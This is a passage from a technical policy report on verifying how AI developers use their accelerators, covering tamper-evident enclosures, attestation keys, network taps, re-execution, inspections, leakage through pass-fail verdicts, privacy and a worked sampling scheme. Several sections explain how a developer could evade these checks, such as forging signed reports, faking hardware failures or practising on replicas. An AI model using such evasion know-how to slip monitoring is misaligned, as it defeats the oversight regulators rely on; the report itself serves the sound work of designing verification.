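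Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit any scheme to a small circle of trusted employees, and random inspections to limit it to a small number of chips. Their example of corporate cheating is the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. But dozens of employees is more than a very small circle, and Volkswagen cheated despite having a valuable reputation to lose.

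Ansari is somewhat reassured that physical attacks do not scale, even for states. A state could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one, so the more serious danger is a hidden weakness that reaches every chip in a production run. The difficulty of altering many chips is more reassuring for a limit on very large training runs than for a rule about research agents, which need far fewer chips.

### Whoever holds the signing keys

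A developer would not need to open any chips if it could get false reports signed elsewhere. The verifier trusts a report because the vendor's root key certifies the chip's key. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify new keys can, in principle, produce valid reports about any software without having a chip. The verifier therefore relies on the vendor to guard its keys and to refuse if a large customer or its own government asks it to misuse them.

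Spreading trust across several companies helps only if each company's signature covers the same fact. A server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU produces reports from both vendors, but the GPU report covers only the GPU's own firmware and settings. Someone with AMD's signing key could forge the report about which model was running and attach a genuine GPU report.

The problem is worse when the developer designs its own accelerators. Google already does, and O'Gara and colleagues list chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. As its own vendor, such a developer writes the chip's fixed start-up code, certifies the keys and publishes the hashes that the verifier should expect. A verifier who accepts a valid report from one of these chips is therefore relying only on the developer's word.

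An outside body could take over part of the vendor's role. Each chip would generate its own key pair at the factory, and the outside body would certify the public key. The private key would stay inside the chip, as long as the circuit has no hidden way to read it out. Because the developer designed that circuit, the verifier would also have to examine the design and some finished chips, or else use a separate device, made by someone else, to monitor the accelerator.

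### Enclosures that show or react to tampering

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to alter it, and tamper-resistant if the cost would stop some attackers but not all. An attacker may get into a tamper-evident device, but an inspector can detect the tampering quickly and cheaply. A tamper-respondent device reacts to the attempt, for instance by deleting its keys.

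Petrie and Aarne's design, FlexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts the accelerator and the Guarantee Processor that monitors it inside a secure enclosure. One version of the enclosure has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone disconnects the power.

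Another version, called a physically unclonable function (PUF), needs no battery because it derives a secret key from the enclosure's mesh. Each time the device starts, a circuit measures tiny manufacturing variations in the mesh and computes the key from them. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key and can't sign anything. Computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the PUF with sensors that respond in about a millisecond.

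When the sensors detect an intrusion, deleting the signing key is enough if the goal is to verify past use. Each device could regularly send an "all OK" signal, and inspectors would visit any that went silent. Enforcing a promise about future use, such as never running an unlicensed model, requires more than this, because the owner might openly break in and keep using the chip. For that case, Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying the accelerator, for example with a surge of voltage from a capacitor.

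False alarms are expensive if an enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the accelerator inside. Even if each enclosure gave only one false alarm in a hundred years, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 1,000 accelerators a year. If the enclosure deleted a key instead, a false alarm would require only an inspection and a new key.

Companies have sold secure enclosures for decades, but for much smaller and cooler devices. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne found four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per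 device.

The enclosure could surround a single chip, a server, a rack or an entire building. Larger enclosures are easier to add to existing data centres because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but someone will need to open them for repairs more often. To avoid some of these repairs, operators could seal in spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. That works fairly well in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches. It works less well for Google's TPUs, which are arranged in a grid, because one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

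### A monitor on the only way in

The accuracy of the Guarantee Processor's records depends on how well it can observe the accelerator. If it relies on other components for data instead of observing the accelerator directly, a developer could alter those components to send it false data.

Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", in which all data and instructions must pass through the Guarantee Processor to reach the accelerator. The interlock also encrypts all data leaving the accelerator so that only approved devices can read it. A developer could not secretly connect two clusters it had declared separate, because the second cluster would lack the keys to decrypt data from the first. The verifier does not need to know how the accelerator works internally, which would help if the developer under suspicion had designed the chip.

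The most practical place for an interlock is probably the network card. Amazon already uses its own network cards, called Nitro, as a security boundary between customers. But a network card handles only the traffic between servers or racks, and GPUs inside a server exchange data over faster links. Either the enclosure has to surround all the GPUs connected by those links, or the interlock has to handle the links too. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the fastest links on an H100 would take computing power equal to 3% of the chip's own.

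A single enclosure can have much stronger defences than security blocks spread across the chip, but if those defences fail, everything inside is exposed. An alternative design for enforcing licences spreads thousands of tiny security blocks over the accelerator, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks so small have room for good defences against physical attack.

### Open designs for the root of trust

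Both sides have to trust the Guarantee Processor, so its design should be open to inspection. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds the keys and checks the first software to run. Caliptra is for data-centre chips. According to Gloria Z, commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open designs of this kind.

Publishing the design lets outsiders search it for flaws and back doors. It does not show that the factory built what the designers published. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to check:

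- Auditors pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare the scans with the design.
- The makers use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure makes physical irregularities easier to spot.
- Three processors from different manufacturers run the same checks, and the majority decides. A single dishonest processor would then be outvoted, although it might still be able to sabotage the accelerator.

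Cankaya doubts that scans could satisfy rival states. Researchers have shown that a factory could hide a malicious change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He adds that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

A national regulator has an easier task, since it mainly needs to know that the developer did not influence the factory. An open root of trust from an independent maker could provide that assurance, even inside an accelerator that the developer designed. But the rest of the accelerator would remain closed, and if the root of trust gets its information from the developer's circuits, it could work correctly and still sign something false.

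### Guards and inspectors

Since no enclosure is certain to hold, Cankaya assumes that people and cameras will watch the hardware as well. He divides the work like this:

| How often | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Continuously | Who enters the building and which devices they touch; the cables to the verifier's equipment; unusual radio or sound signals from the servers; the outer perimeter |
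| At random intervals | Seals; optical parts and sensors; whether each monitoring device is really the one that its maker supplied |

Data centres already have cameras, but a verifier would need its own, or at least a recording that the developer could not edit. Repairs need special rules, because replacing a faulty part gives a technician an excuse to open an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting how often this happens and controlling access when it does. A simple version would require someone from each side to attend and apply a new seal afterwards.

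Seals are cheap, and nuclear inspectors have long relied on them. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals can be defeated, but they think a developer would struggle to defeat the seals across a large fraction of a data centre without someone noticing.

### Hardware that each side checks for itself

Cankaya prefers a design in which each side trusts only its own processors, rather than searching for a chip that both sides trust. No message leaves until the other side has been able to check it. The network taps work this way, since the developer recomputes every hash that the verifier's tap sends out.

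The developer may still worry that the tap hides information in the timing or colour of its light pulses. The developer's own relay can remove any such information by converting the light to an electrical signal and back before it leaves the building. But the relay could change the hashes, so the verifier has reason to distrust it. A splitter therefore sends a copy of the relay's output back to the tap, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

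Only the splitters and a few other optical parts need joint inspection. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, with no circuits where anything could be hidden. Either side could examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The verifier would notice if a developer switched off a tap, because the hashes would stop. To defeat the system, the developer would have to make the tap keep producing hashes of believable traffic that could pass a later re-run. The computers that re-run the records come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, because a flaw common to all of them would defeat the comparison.

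This approach avoids the problem of self-designed chips because it doesn't depend on trusting a TPU or Google's signing keys. However, nobody has yet built and attacked the complete system. It also needs guards to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps, and it reveals little about work that never crosses the monitored boundary. A domestic regulator might use the taps to monitor what crosses the boundary and rely on attestation for what happens inside.

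### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

A tamper-proof chip would have to withstand every attack for its whole working life. Cankaya thinks full assurance against a highly capable owner is unlikely in the near future, if it is ever possible. The case for settling for tamper-evidence depends on the developer being a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Cankaya takes the condition for deterring one from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

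probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If a secret research project were worth $2 billion to a developer, and exposure would cost it $10 billion in fines and lost business, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it.

Even mediocre seals could reach that level. Suppose the developer opens the enclosures of 1,000 accelerators out of 100,000, and inspectors detect the tampering in only one in five of the opened enclosures they examine. Each random inspection then has a 0.2% chance of exposing the developer. After 300 inspections, the chance of detection is about 45%, and after 1,500 it is 95%. If the developer needed to open only 100 enclosures, 1,500 inspections would still have a 26% chance of catching it.

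A covert attacker fails the first time it leaves a trace, so it can't keep trying after each failure as an open attacker can. A verifier can therefore combine several imperfect methods. If seals, power sensors and re-runs each had an independent 30% chance of revealing a violation, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one of them would reveal it.

They may not be independent, though, and the developer can practise. Cankaya warns that an attacker could test its methods on a replica and use only those that reliably work. A company that owns 100,000 accelerators has many chips to practise on. The verifier could make this harder by withholding some of its seals and sensors from the developer until installation, and by changing them from time to time. O'Gara and colleagues observe that if each new generation of chips fixes the last one's weaknesses, attackers have to start again every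 two or three years.

Ansari also argues for tamper-evidence, comparing it with nuclear safeguards, under which violations are meant to leave traces that inspectors can find before anyone has built a bomb. But an AI developer may have finished its secret project and trained the next model by the time an inspector sees a broken seal. Regular "all OK" signals and frequent visits would shorten the delay. Tamper-evidence also does not protect against a developer, or a government behind it, that decides to break the rules openly.

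### Telling cheating from malfunction

A developer caught tampering could blame a fault, just as it could after a failed re-run, and real faults are common enough to make that believable. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day, or 1,600 a month. Even if the interruptions occurred independently, the monthly total would often vary by 40 either way. If each one took an accelerator out of monitoring, a developer could fake 40 extra failures a month without the total looking odd. After three months, it would have 120 accelerators that the verifier believed were broken.

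Statistics alone would probably not reveal that a developer had reported working chips as broken, but inspectors could ask to see those chips. If the developer had to hand over every chip it reported broken, with the seal intact, it could not keep using them. A missing chip would count against the developer, whatever the explanation.

Faults that leave no broken part are harder to resolve. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before relying on it, so that they know which false alarms to expect and what causes them. He also wants them to agree in advance on an investigation process in which each step reveals more than the last. For a failed re-run, the developer might first correct the logged settings, then repeat the computation on the original machine with an inspector watching, and finally hand over the machine for examination.

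A wrong finding could be disastrous between rival states, and Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example. A national regulator could instead make the developer responsible for keeping the monitoring working, and fine a company whose devices failed more often than an agreed limit, without having to prove cheating. The limit would have to allow for accidental faults, and a developer could tamper slowly enough to stay just below it, so the regulator would still need to investigate some failures within the limit.

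## What verification reveals, and to whom

Even developers that follow the rules have reason to worry about monitoring, because equipment that could expose a hidden training run also handles model weights, research, and customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak sensitive information, slow innovation, and concentrate information and power.

### Who could lose what

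The developer's most valuable files are its weights, since a rival with a copy could run the model immediately. Training methods are easier to leak because a useful trick may fit on one page. Research plans can leak without anyone opening a file, because someone who knows the size and dates of a training run can guess what the company will release and when.

On shared hardware, a network tap records customers' prompts along with the developer's own. Baker and colleagues mention that customers might send medical records or classified intelligence. Some AI companies promise not to store prompts ("zero data retention"), and a rule requiring them to keep a year of traffic would break that promise. The developer could run internal work on separate pods and tap only those. But it could then hide research agents on the customer pods, so the verifier would need some check there too.

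Staff have less protection than customers. If every internal request carries an identity and a purpose, a year of logs shows in detail how each engineer works, including mistakes and abandoned ideas. Managers could use the logs to rank people. They could also identify who asked the model how to report a violation, which would undermine the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues treat as a separate layer of verification. Inspectors rarely need to know who did a piece of work to decide whether it was AI research, so the logs could record a project code instead of a name. This would help as long as someone other than the managers held the list linking codes to people.

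Verification could reveal the location of chips abroad, and their owners may fear that a foreign government could switch the chips off. A list of data centres might also help an enemy choose military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

### What each mechanism discloses

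| Mechanism | What the verifier sees | What the developer must store | What metadata could suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Chip identities, software hashes and versions | Source code and builds for review | How often the software changes, and how many machines run each version |
| Committed logs | A daily hash, and any entries it requests | The full logs | The number of entries, from the length of a proof |
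| Network taps | A stream of hashes, and labels if the developer supplies them | The traffic, or the means to reproduce it | How heavily staff or customers use the models, hour by hour |
| Re-execution on site | A verdict | Traffic, settings and every version of the weights | The size of the model, from how long a check takes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof, and usually the model's architecture | The records behind the proof | The approximate size of the model |
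| Power sensors | Power readings, or only a "training" or "inference" label | Little or nothing | When training runs start, stop and fail |
| AI inspector | Answers from a short fixed list | The files, and a private record of the session | The size of a code base, from how long the audit takes |
| Location checks | Chip identities and reply times | A signing key in each chip | When the owner adds or moves chips |

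Cankaya notes that standard zero-knowledge proof systems hide a model's weights but require the number of layers and other features of its architecture to be public. Researchers have built a version that also hides the architecture, but only for image-recognition networks.

### What timing and volume give away

Metadata is information about a record other than its contents, such as its time and size. Gloria Z warns that someone who knows when certain requests were sent could match those times to the traffic on a machine and identify anonymous users.

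A stream of hashes reveals roughly how many tokens a developer's chips are processing. At 150 tokens per hash, as in the Oxford paper's example, 1,000 hashes a second means about 150,000 tokens a second. If that figure tripled in the developer's research pods one week, the verifier might guess that staff had started using a new model, perhaps months before its release.

Power readings can reveal the size of a training run. Suppose a meter shows the rhythm of training for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at a site with 50,000 GPUs, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and running at 40% of that speed:

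50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

A competitor or an investor would find that number very useful.

The counters inside a processor can reveal even more. They might help a verifier compare declared work with actual use, but Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance, which used them to extract secrets from a protected program.

In Cankaya's design, the developer can obscure some of these signals by having its relay send messages to the verifier in batches or at random intervals. Hourly batches would hide the minute-by-minute pattern but still reveal the hourly total, and they would make the hashes' arrival times less precise. A regulator that caps compute needs totals, so the two sides would mostly negotiate over how coarse the totals can be. For an annual cap, monthly figures might be enough.

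### Keeping the evidence in the building

Cankaya would not let confidential data leave the monitored building even in encrypted form, which is why his re-runs take place on site.

Nuclear arms control provides a precedent for limiting what inspectors see. A system called CIVET analysed radiation readings from warheads but showed inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result. It used simple hardware and software that both sides had developed. Re-running a large AI model takes far more complicated equipment, which is harder to inspect for hidden functions.

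A fixed format leaves little room for a hidden message. An inspector could hide data in the wording of a written report, but in Cankaya's design the verdict is either pass or fail, and the developer's own computers work out which it should be and block the other. Baker and colleagues likewise advise developers to check the content of outgoing data as well as the amount.

The developer also needs some assurance that the tests won't probe for trade secrets. If it can read the tests, it can refuse any that do, but it can also prepare to pass the others. Baker and colleagues suggest that the tests could stay private while an agreed program limits what they can do, for example by letting a test run the model but not read individual weights.

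These protections are strongest while the developer keeps passing the checks. If a result is suspicious, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier request more output, then have progressively more people examine the records, starting with the developer's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier could read the code. An honest developer can therefore lose some privacy because of a false alarm.

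Putting an evaluation room in every data centre avoids moving secrets between sites, but each room is another place where they could leak. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared rooms would be safer. Inspectors could also carry secrets out, so he suggests using teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

### How much a one-bit verdict can carry

A pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit of information, but a verifier can learn more from several verdicts. Suppose a verifier could write any test it liked and wanted to know how many layers model M has. If there were 1,024 plausible answers, it could test whether the number is in the upper half of the range, then halve the remaining range with each new test. Ten verdicts would be enough, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

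At 3,000 verdicts a day, at most about 1.1 million bits, or 137 kilobytes, could leak each year. A one-terabyte model would take over 7 million years to leak at that rate, but one year's leak could contain about 20,000 words of text. It could also easily contain an encryption key, which is typically 256 bits. A verifier that already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key, so there is good reason to keep even encrypted data in the building.

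If the developer can review every test and check every verdict, the verifier can't extract secrets so openly. But the verifier could still make its computer in the evaluation room disagree, which would block the verdict, and the missing verdict would act as a signal. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and wants both sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which they investigate.

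One bit per fault may be too low. If the verifier can see which of 3,000 checks failed, a single fault can signal any number from 1 to 3,000, which is worth between 11 and 12 bits. The general limit is:

leaked bits ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(number of different patterns the verifier could see)

Suppose the room releases one combined verdict a day and the two sides allow up to three faults a year. There is one way to have no faults, 365 ways to have one, 66,430 to have two and 8,038,030 to have three. That makes about 8.1 million possible patterns, or 23 bits. The table compares this with other arrangements.

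| What the verifier sees | Most that could leak in a year, with no limit on faults | With at most three faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| One combined verdict a day | 365 bits | 23 bits |
| 3,000 separate verdicts a day | About 1.1 million bits | 58 bits |

Limiting the number of faults therefore limits how much information can leak, and with this limit a 256-bit key could not leak within a year under either arrangement. However, real equipment would probably fail more than three times a year, and the verifier can't tell from a combined verdict which record to investigate.

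The budget has to cover the whole period of monitoring. Rowstron's system limits the number of questions in each session, but 100 sessions of 40 questions could reveal 8,000 bits. Cankaya has not settled on an acceptable total, but warns that even a few bits could matter.

### Storing other people's prompts

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Privacy is the real obstacle, and they suggest several ways to reduce the risk:

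- Customers with little data vouch for it themselves, and nobody stores it for verification.
- Large customers keep their own logs and submit them when asked.
- The developer deletes records after a few days if no discrepancy appears.
- The developer encrypts the records and keeps them in the customer's own country.
- The verifier picks a small random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and the developer keeps only that sample.

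The last option could remove most of the stored data. If the verifier picked one in every 1,000 records from a billion, the developer would keep those million and delete the rest, which would still be more than enough for a check of 3,000. The developer might try to influence the choice, for instance by generating duplicates of a request until the verifier picks a harmless one, so the rules would have to prevent that.

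Deleting records early conflicts with Cankaya's plan to re-examine old records with better software. If a developer may delete its records after a week, it has to fool inspectors only for that week. One compromise would be to keep records of internal use for years and customers' records for days. Staff would then have less privacy than customers, and letting data owners keep their own logs would not protect staff, because their employer owns the data.

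### China's questions and Nvidia's denial

Governments may distrust a reporting function even if nobody has misused it. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that in 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. The United States had lifted restrictions on exports of the chip before the summons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions.

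Nvidia denied the allegation in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He wrote that its chips have no backdoors, spyware or kill switches (functions that disable a chip remotely). The company also urged American policymakers to abandon proposals to build tracking or disabling functions into hardware. Outsiders can't easily confirm such a denial because the chip's design is secret.

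Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* distinguishes functions built into hardware from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "remote wipe". Nvidia's location software was optional when TRT World reported on it, but Nvidia now plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use it, so the distinction protects such companies less.

A verification function built into every chip gives every foreign buyer a reason for suspicion, including buyers the rule does not cover. Devices installed at a few developers' sites would probably cause much less suspicion.

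### What carries over from the Clipper chip

Nvidia's post compares built-in controls to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper offered strong encryption with key escrow, so the government could obtain a copy of a user's key and decrypt their messages. Nvidia notes that security researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper and that government access undermined users' confidence. The company has an interest in the comparison because it sells chips worldwide and opposes mandatory hardware controls.

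Comparing hardware verification to the Clipper chip is misleading in one respect. Clipper's keys could decrypt people's communications, but a verifier needs only public keys to check an attestation, and those can't decrypt anything. Nobody can feasibly turn a well-made hash back into a prompt either, so someone who stole the verifier's files would get hashes and totals but no conversations.

The comparison holds better for security flaws. If every chip has the same mandatory component, one mistake in it affects them all, and owners can't easily replace it. The comparison also holds for the loss of confidence, as the dispute over the H20 shows. The closest parallel may be the Oxford proposal that developers store the keys to their encrypted traffic alongside the traffic itself. The developer would hold those keys instead of the government, but an intruder who gained access to the store could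 read everything in it.

### From reporting to remote disabling

The same function can serve different purposes. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a location report could let an owner show that it still has its chips, or let a government deactivate chips in a prohibited country. They also describe licences that expire after a set amount of computing, after which the owner needs a new one from the regulator. Chip designers could also use monitoring commercially, for example to catch customers who train AI on cheaper gaming GPUs against the terms of service.

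Some reporting schemes already include a form of remote control. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal for certificate receipts, for instance, the issuer could restrict a chip by withholding receipts.

Accounts differ on how the Chip Security Act treats kill switches. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) describes the bill as calling for an assessment of mechanisms to stop unauthorised use, popularly known as kill switches. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, states in *The Chip Security Act* that the text explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the clause it cites only bars interpreting the bill as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban.

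Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards against abuse. Disabling a chip could require approval from several parties. Alternatively, a known group of the developer's own chips could grant the licences, while the verifier monitors all communication with that group. The verifier would learn of every licence but could not refuse one. Sabotaging that group could still cut off the whole fleet, so the developer would keep spares in secure places.

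Monitoring devices could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Besides open designs and random inspections, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the devices off the internet so that nobody could easily send a shutdown command to many at once.

### Can privacy and verification share the same hardware?

Gloria Z rejects the idea that people must give up privacy as a "freedom tax" for AI safety. A rule could require safety filters and logging, and an auditor could use attestation to check for them without reading any requests. Companies that sell private AI services have to solve many of the same problems anyway. Gloria Z adds that auditors could also use attestation to check that a government is not using AI for surveillance.

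This argument is convincing for claims about process, such as whether only approved models run or whether a monitor checks every request. It is weaker for rules about the purpose of internal inference, because an inspector has to read the text to check compliance.

Attestation works just as well for bad rules. Changing a few lines could make a filter for weapons research look for criticism of a minister instead, and the new version would produce equally valid reports. Its hash would change, but only people who could see both the hash and the code would have any warning. Publishing every release in a public log, as some private AI services do, would make it harder to hide such a change or to send one person's requests to a special version.

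Cankaya's evaluation room carries a greater risk because he wants it to run new software on old records. A government could use this to search years of prompts for things the original rules didn't cover. Requiring both sides to sign any code before it runs would be a strong safeguard between rival states, because either could refuse. Within one country, the government might pressure the developer into signing, and customers and staff would have no say. Requiring an independent body's signature as well would give them some protection.

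A regulator that monitored every leading developer would know how much compute each one has and when its training runs fail. Officials could leak this information or use it to favour one company. Baker and colleagues think a third party might be easier to trust, but it could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

Another way to prevent overreach is to monitor only very large users. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which excludes most companies and universities. That threshold suits rules about frontier training runs, but it could miss a hundred hidden chips running research agents. To find those, a regulator would have to monitor smaller data centres and ordinary cloud customers, and so collect information about many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

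## Readiness, cost and a worked scheme for one developer

A regulator that wanted to check internal AI use today could buy some of the equipment and borrow prototypes of other pieces, but the rest has not been built. IFP considers none of the verification technologies mature. It adds that barely 50 people in the world work on them, by some optimistic counts.

Ansari graded 20 mechanisms in April 2026, using a scale based on technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 for a concept to 9 for a system in operation. Baker and colleagues listed the unsolved problems for each type of verification. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with the statistical re-execution test DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The table draws on all three and adds time and cost estimates from other studies. A dash means none of these sources gives a figure.

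| Mechanism | Status | Missing step | Fits existing chips? | Published time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Commercial use | Protection against the chips' owner | Yes, from Nvidia's Hopper generation on | Slowdown of under 1% to over a third |
| Location checks | Commercial use | Landmarks near each site; keys the owner cannot copy | Yes, with new software | From under $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year |
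| Inventory and inspections | Commercial use, as stock audits | Sellers' delivery records; a right of entry | Yes | – |
| Network taps and committed logs | Prototyped | Attack tests; taps for the fastest links | Yes | About €22.5 million to store a year's traffic from 100,000 GPUs |
| Re-running inference | Prototyped | A checking room that both sides trust; a version for TPUs | Yes | About 30 to several thousand server CPUs |
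| Power-based classification | Prototyped | Tests on large clusters and reinforcement learning | Yes, with added sensors | – |
| AI inspectors | Prototyped | Tests on the purpose of real agent sessions | Yes | 20–85 minutes per audit |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototyped on small models | Proofs for frontier models; *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists seven open problems | Yes | 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model |
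| Verified training runs | Only designed | Exactly repeatable training on large clusters | Yes, with new software | 36 months to a prototype; 2–10% of a $100 million run |
| Operation counts on the chip | Only designed | A prototype that withstands attack | Only in a weak form | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
| Enclosure with a Guarantee Processor | Only designed | Building one and attacking it | Partly | 3 years and $30 million to a mature prototype |

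### Where the assessments disagree

Ansari rates workload classification as deployable now if the chips' owner cooperates, but says attestation of AI workloads still needs research. Nvidia already sells such attestation, but Ansari is asking whether a mechanism would satisfy a regulator, not a cloud customer. The attestation rating also relies on an older source that says confidential computing does not support jobs on several GPUs, although Yin and Wang have run such jobs on Blackwell chips.

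Ansari also wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw. Kimpson has since published such a rate, though it comes from a single GPU, with sensors that Amodo supplied.

Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the technology. They expect that a determined state could get around both built-in chip features and attached devices until researchers have made substantial progress. Of their six layers of verification, they call only whistleblower programmes ready to implement. But they point out that some attached devices could be added to insecure chips. This matters for the timetable because Ansari's list has no stand-alone network tap, and its estimate of six to eight years or more for the most important mechanisms mainly reflects the time needed to design new chips and replace old ones.

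Taps could arrive sooner because many of their parts are already on sale. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers sell passive optical splitters in volume. Stock exchanges use taps built on reprogrammable chips. These chips can handle links of 800 gigabits a second or more, and mid-range versions can hash traffic at that speed. It is less clear what a developer could still hide from taps in each possible position.

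Amodo publicly describes a field that is making progress, but its engineering grades are less encouraging. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, reports that Amodo graded 17 workstreams: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one, memory wiping, uncertain. The four counts add up to 18, so at least one figure must be wrong, but most of the work has either not started or is not on track. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing has begun attack testing on a test cluster of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

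In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. One version of their plan needs special-purpose devices in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests.

Cost estimates also differ. Ansari cites under $1 million over several years for location checks with several dozen landmark servers. The IAPS estimates are higher because they assume more servers. A regulator checking one developer with a handful of sites would need only a few landmarks, so even the lower figure may be too high.

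### The FlexHEG forecast

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted that a consolidated research effort could produce "compelling prototypes" of FlexHEG, the enclosure with a Guarantee Processor, by the end of 2025. That forecast can now be checked. The memo also set a target of TRL 7 or higher for every component.

In a talk in February 2025, davidad, a supporter of the design, still described it as a concept. He had divided feasibility into six problems, and researchers had not fully solved all of them. In mid-2025, the report series *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which includes Petrie and Aarne's design, listed the enclosure and the processor as future projects. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*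 proposes spending three years and about $30 million to reach TRL 5–6, below the memo's target for 2025.

The forecast depended on a large, coordinated effort, and the memo came with no funding for one. The forecast's failure is therefore weak evidence that the design can't work. But most of the other timetables also depend on someone paying for the work, so a regulator should count them from the date funding arrives.

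### Setting up the scheme

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators. It uses 50,000 for training, 20,000 for research agents, and 30,000 for customers and other inference. A regulator has set two rules: staff and agents may use only models that have passed agreed evaluations, and research agents may use at most 20% of compute, which is exactly the share they use now.

The scheme below uses methods that are in commercial use or at the prototype stage. It follows Cankaya in separating how evidence is collected from how it is evaluated.

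**Enrolment.** Inspectors count the accelerators, compare the total with the sellers' delivery records, and register each chip's public key and location. The inspectors and the developer also agree on definitions. A new model has to run before anyone can evaluate it, so the developer sets aside 1,000 of its training accelerators as a test pool with no connection to the company's code. Reinforcement learning also runs weights that nobody has evaluated yet, but its attempts have to stay in the training pool, where they count as training. The 20% cap covers the inference that runs the research agents but not the training experiments they start.

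For attestation, a small program on the 50,000 inference accelerators hashes each model as it loads and refuses any that is not on the approved list. An outside body asks for signed reports at random times. Between reports, the regulator relies on the logs.

To log traffic, the developer needs network taps on 200 groups of 250 inference accelerators each. It keeps the traffic and a record of which model handled each request and for what purpose, and sends the regulator only hashes.

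### A month of sampling

Each month, the regulator checks 3,000 records in this way:

1. It picks an accelerator and a second of the month at random.
2. The developer produces the record of what that accelerator was doing. If it was handling several requests, the regulator picks one at random.
3. Isolated computers in the developer's building re-run the work and check that the model was on the approved list.
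4. An AI inspector reads the session and decides whether it was the work of a research agent.

This weights the sample by compute, so a job that uses twice as much chip time is twice as likely to be sampled. The share of research agents in the sample is therefore an estimate of their share of compute.

For the first rule, suppose 100 accelerators run an unevaluated model all month and the developer falsifies the records. The usual detection formula gives the sample about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only ten accelerators are involved, the chance is 26% in one month but 97% over a year.

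For the second rule, the regulator needs to know how far the sample might be from the true share. If the inspector makes no mistakes, the estimate will be within this margin 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

A real inspector will make mistakes. Suppose it recognises 95% of research sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then report:

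0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 19% + 4% = 23%

The developer is obeying the rule but appears to be three percentage points over the cap, an error about twice the sampling margin. The inspector misses one point of real research and wrongly counts four points of other work as research, because there is four times as much other work to misjudge.

The usual correction for known error rates recovers the true share:

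(23% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 20%

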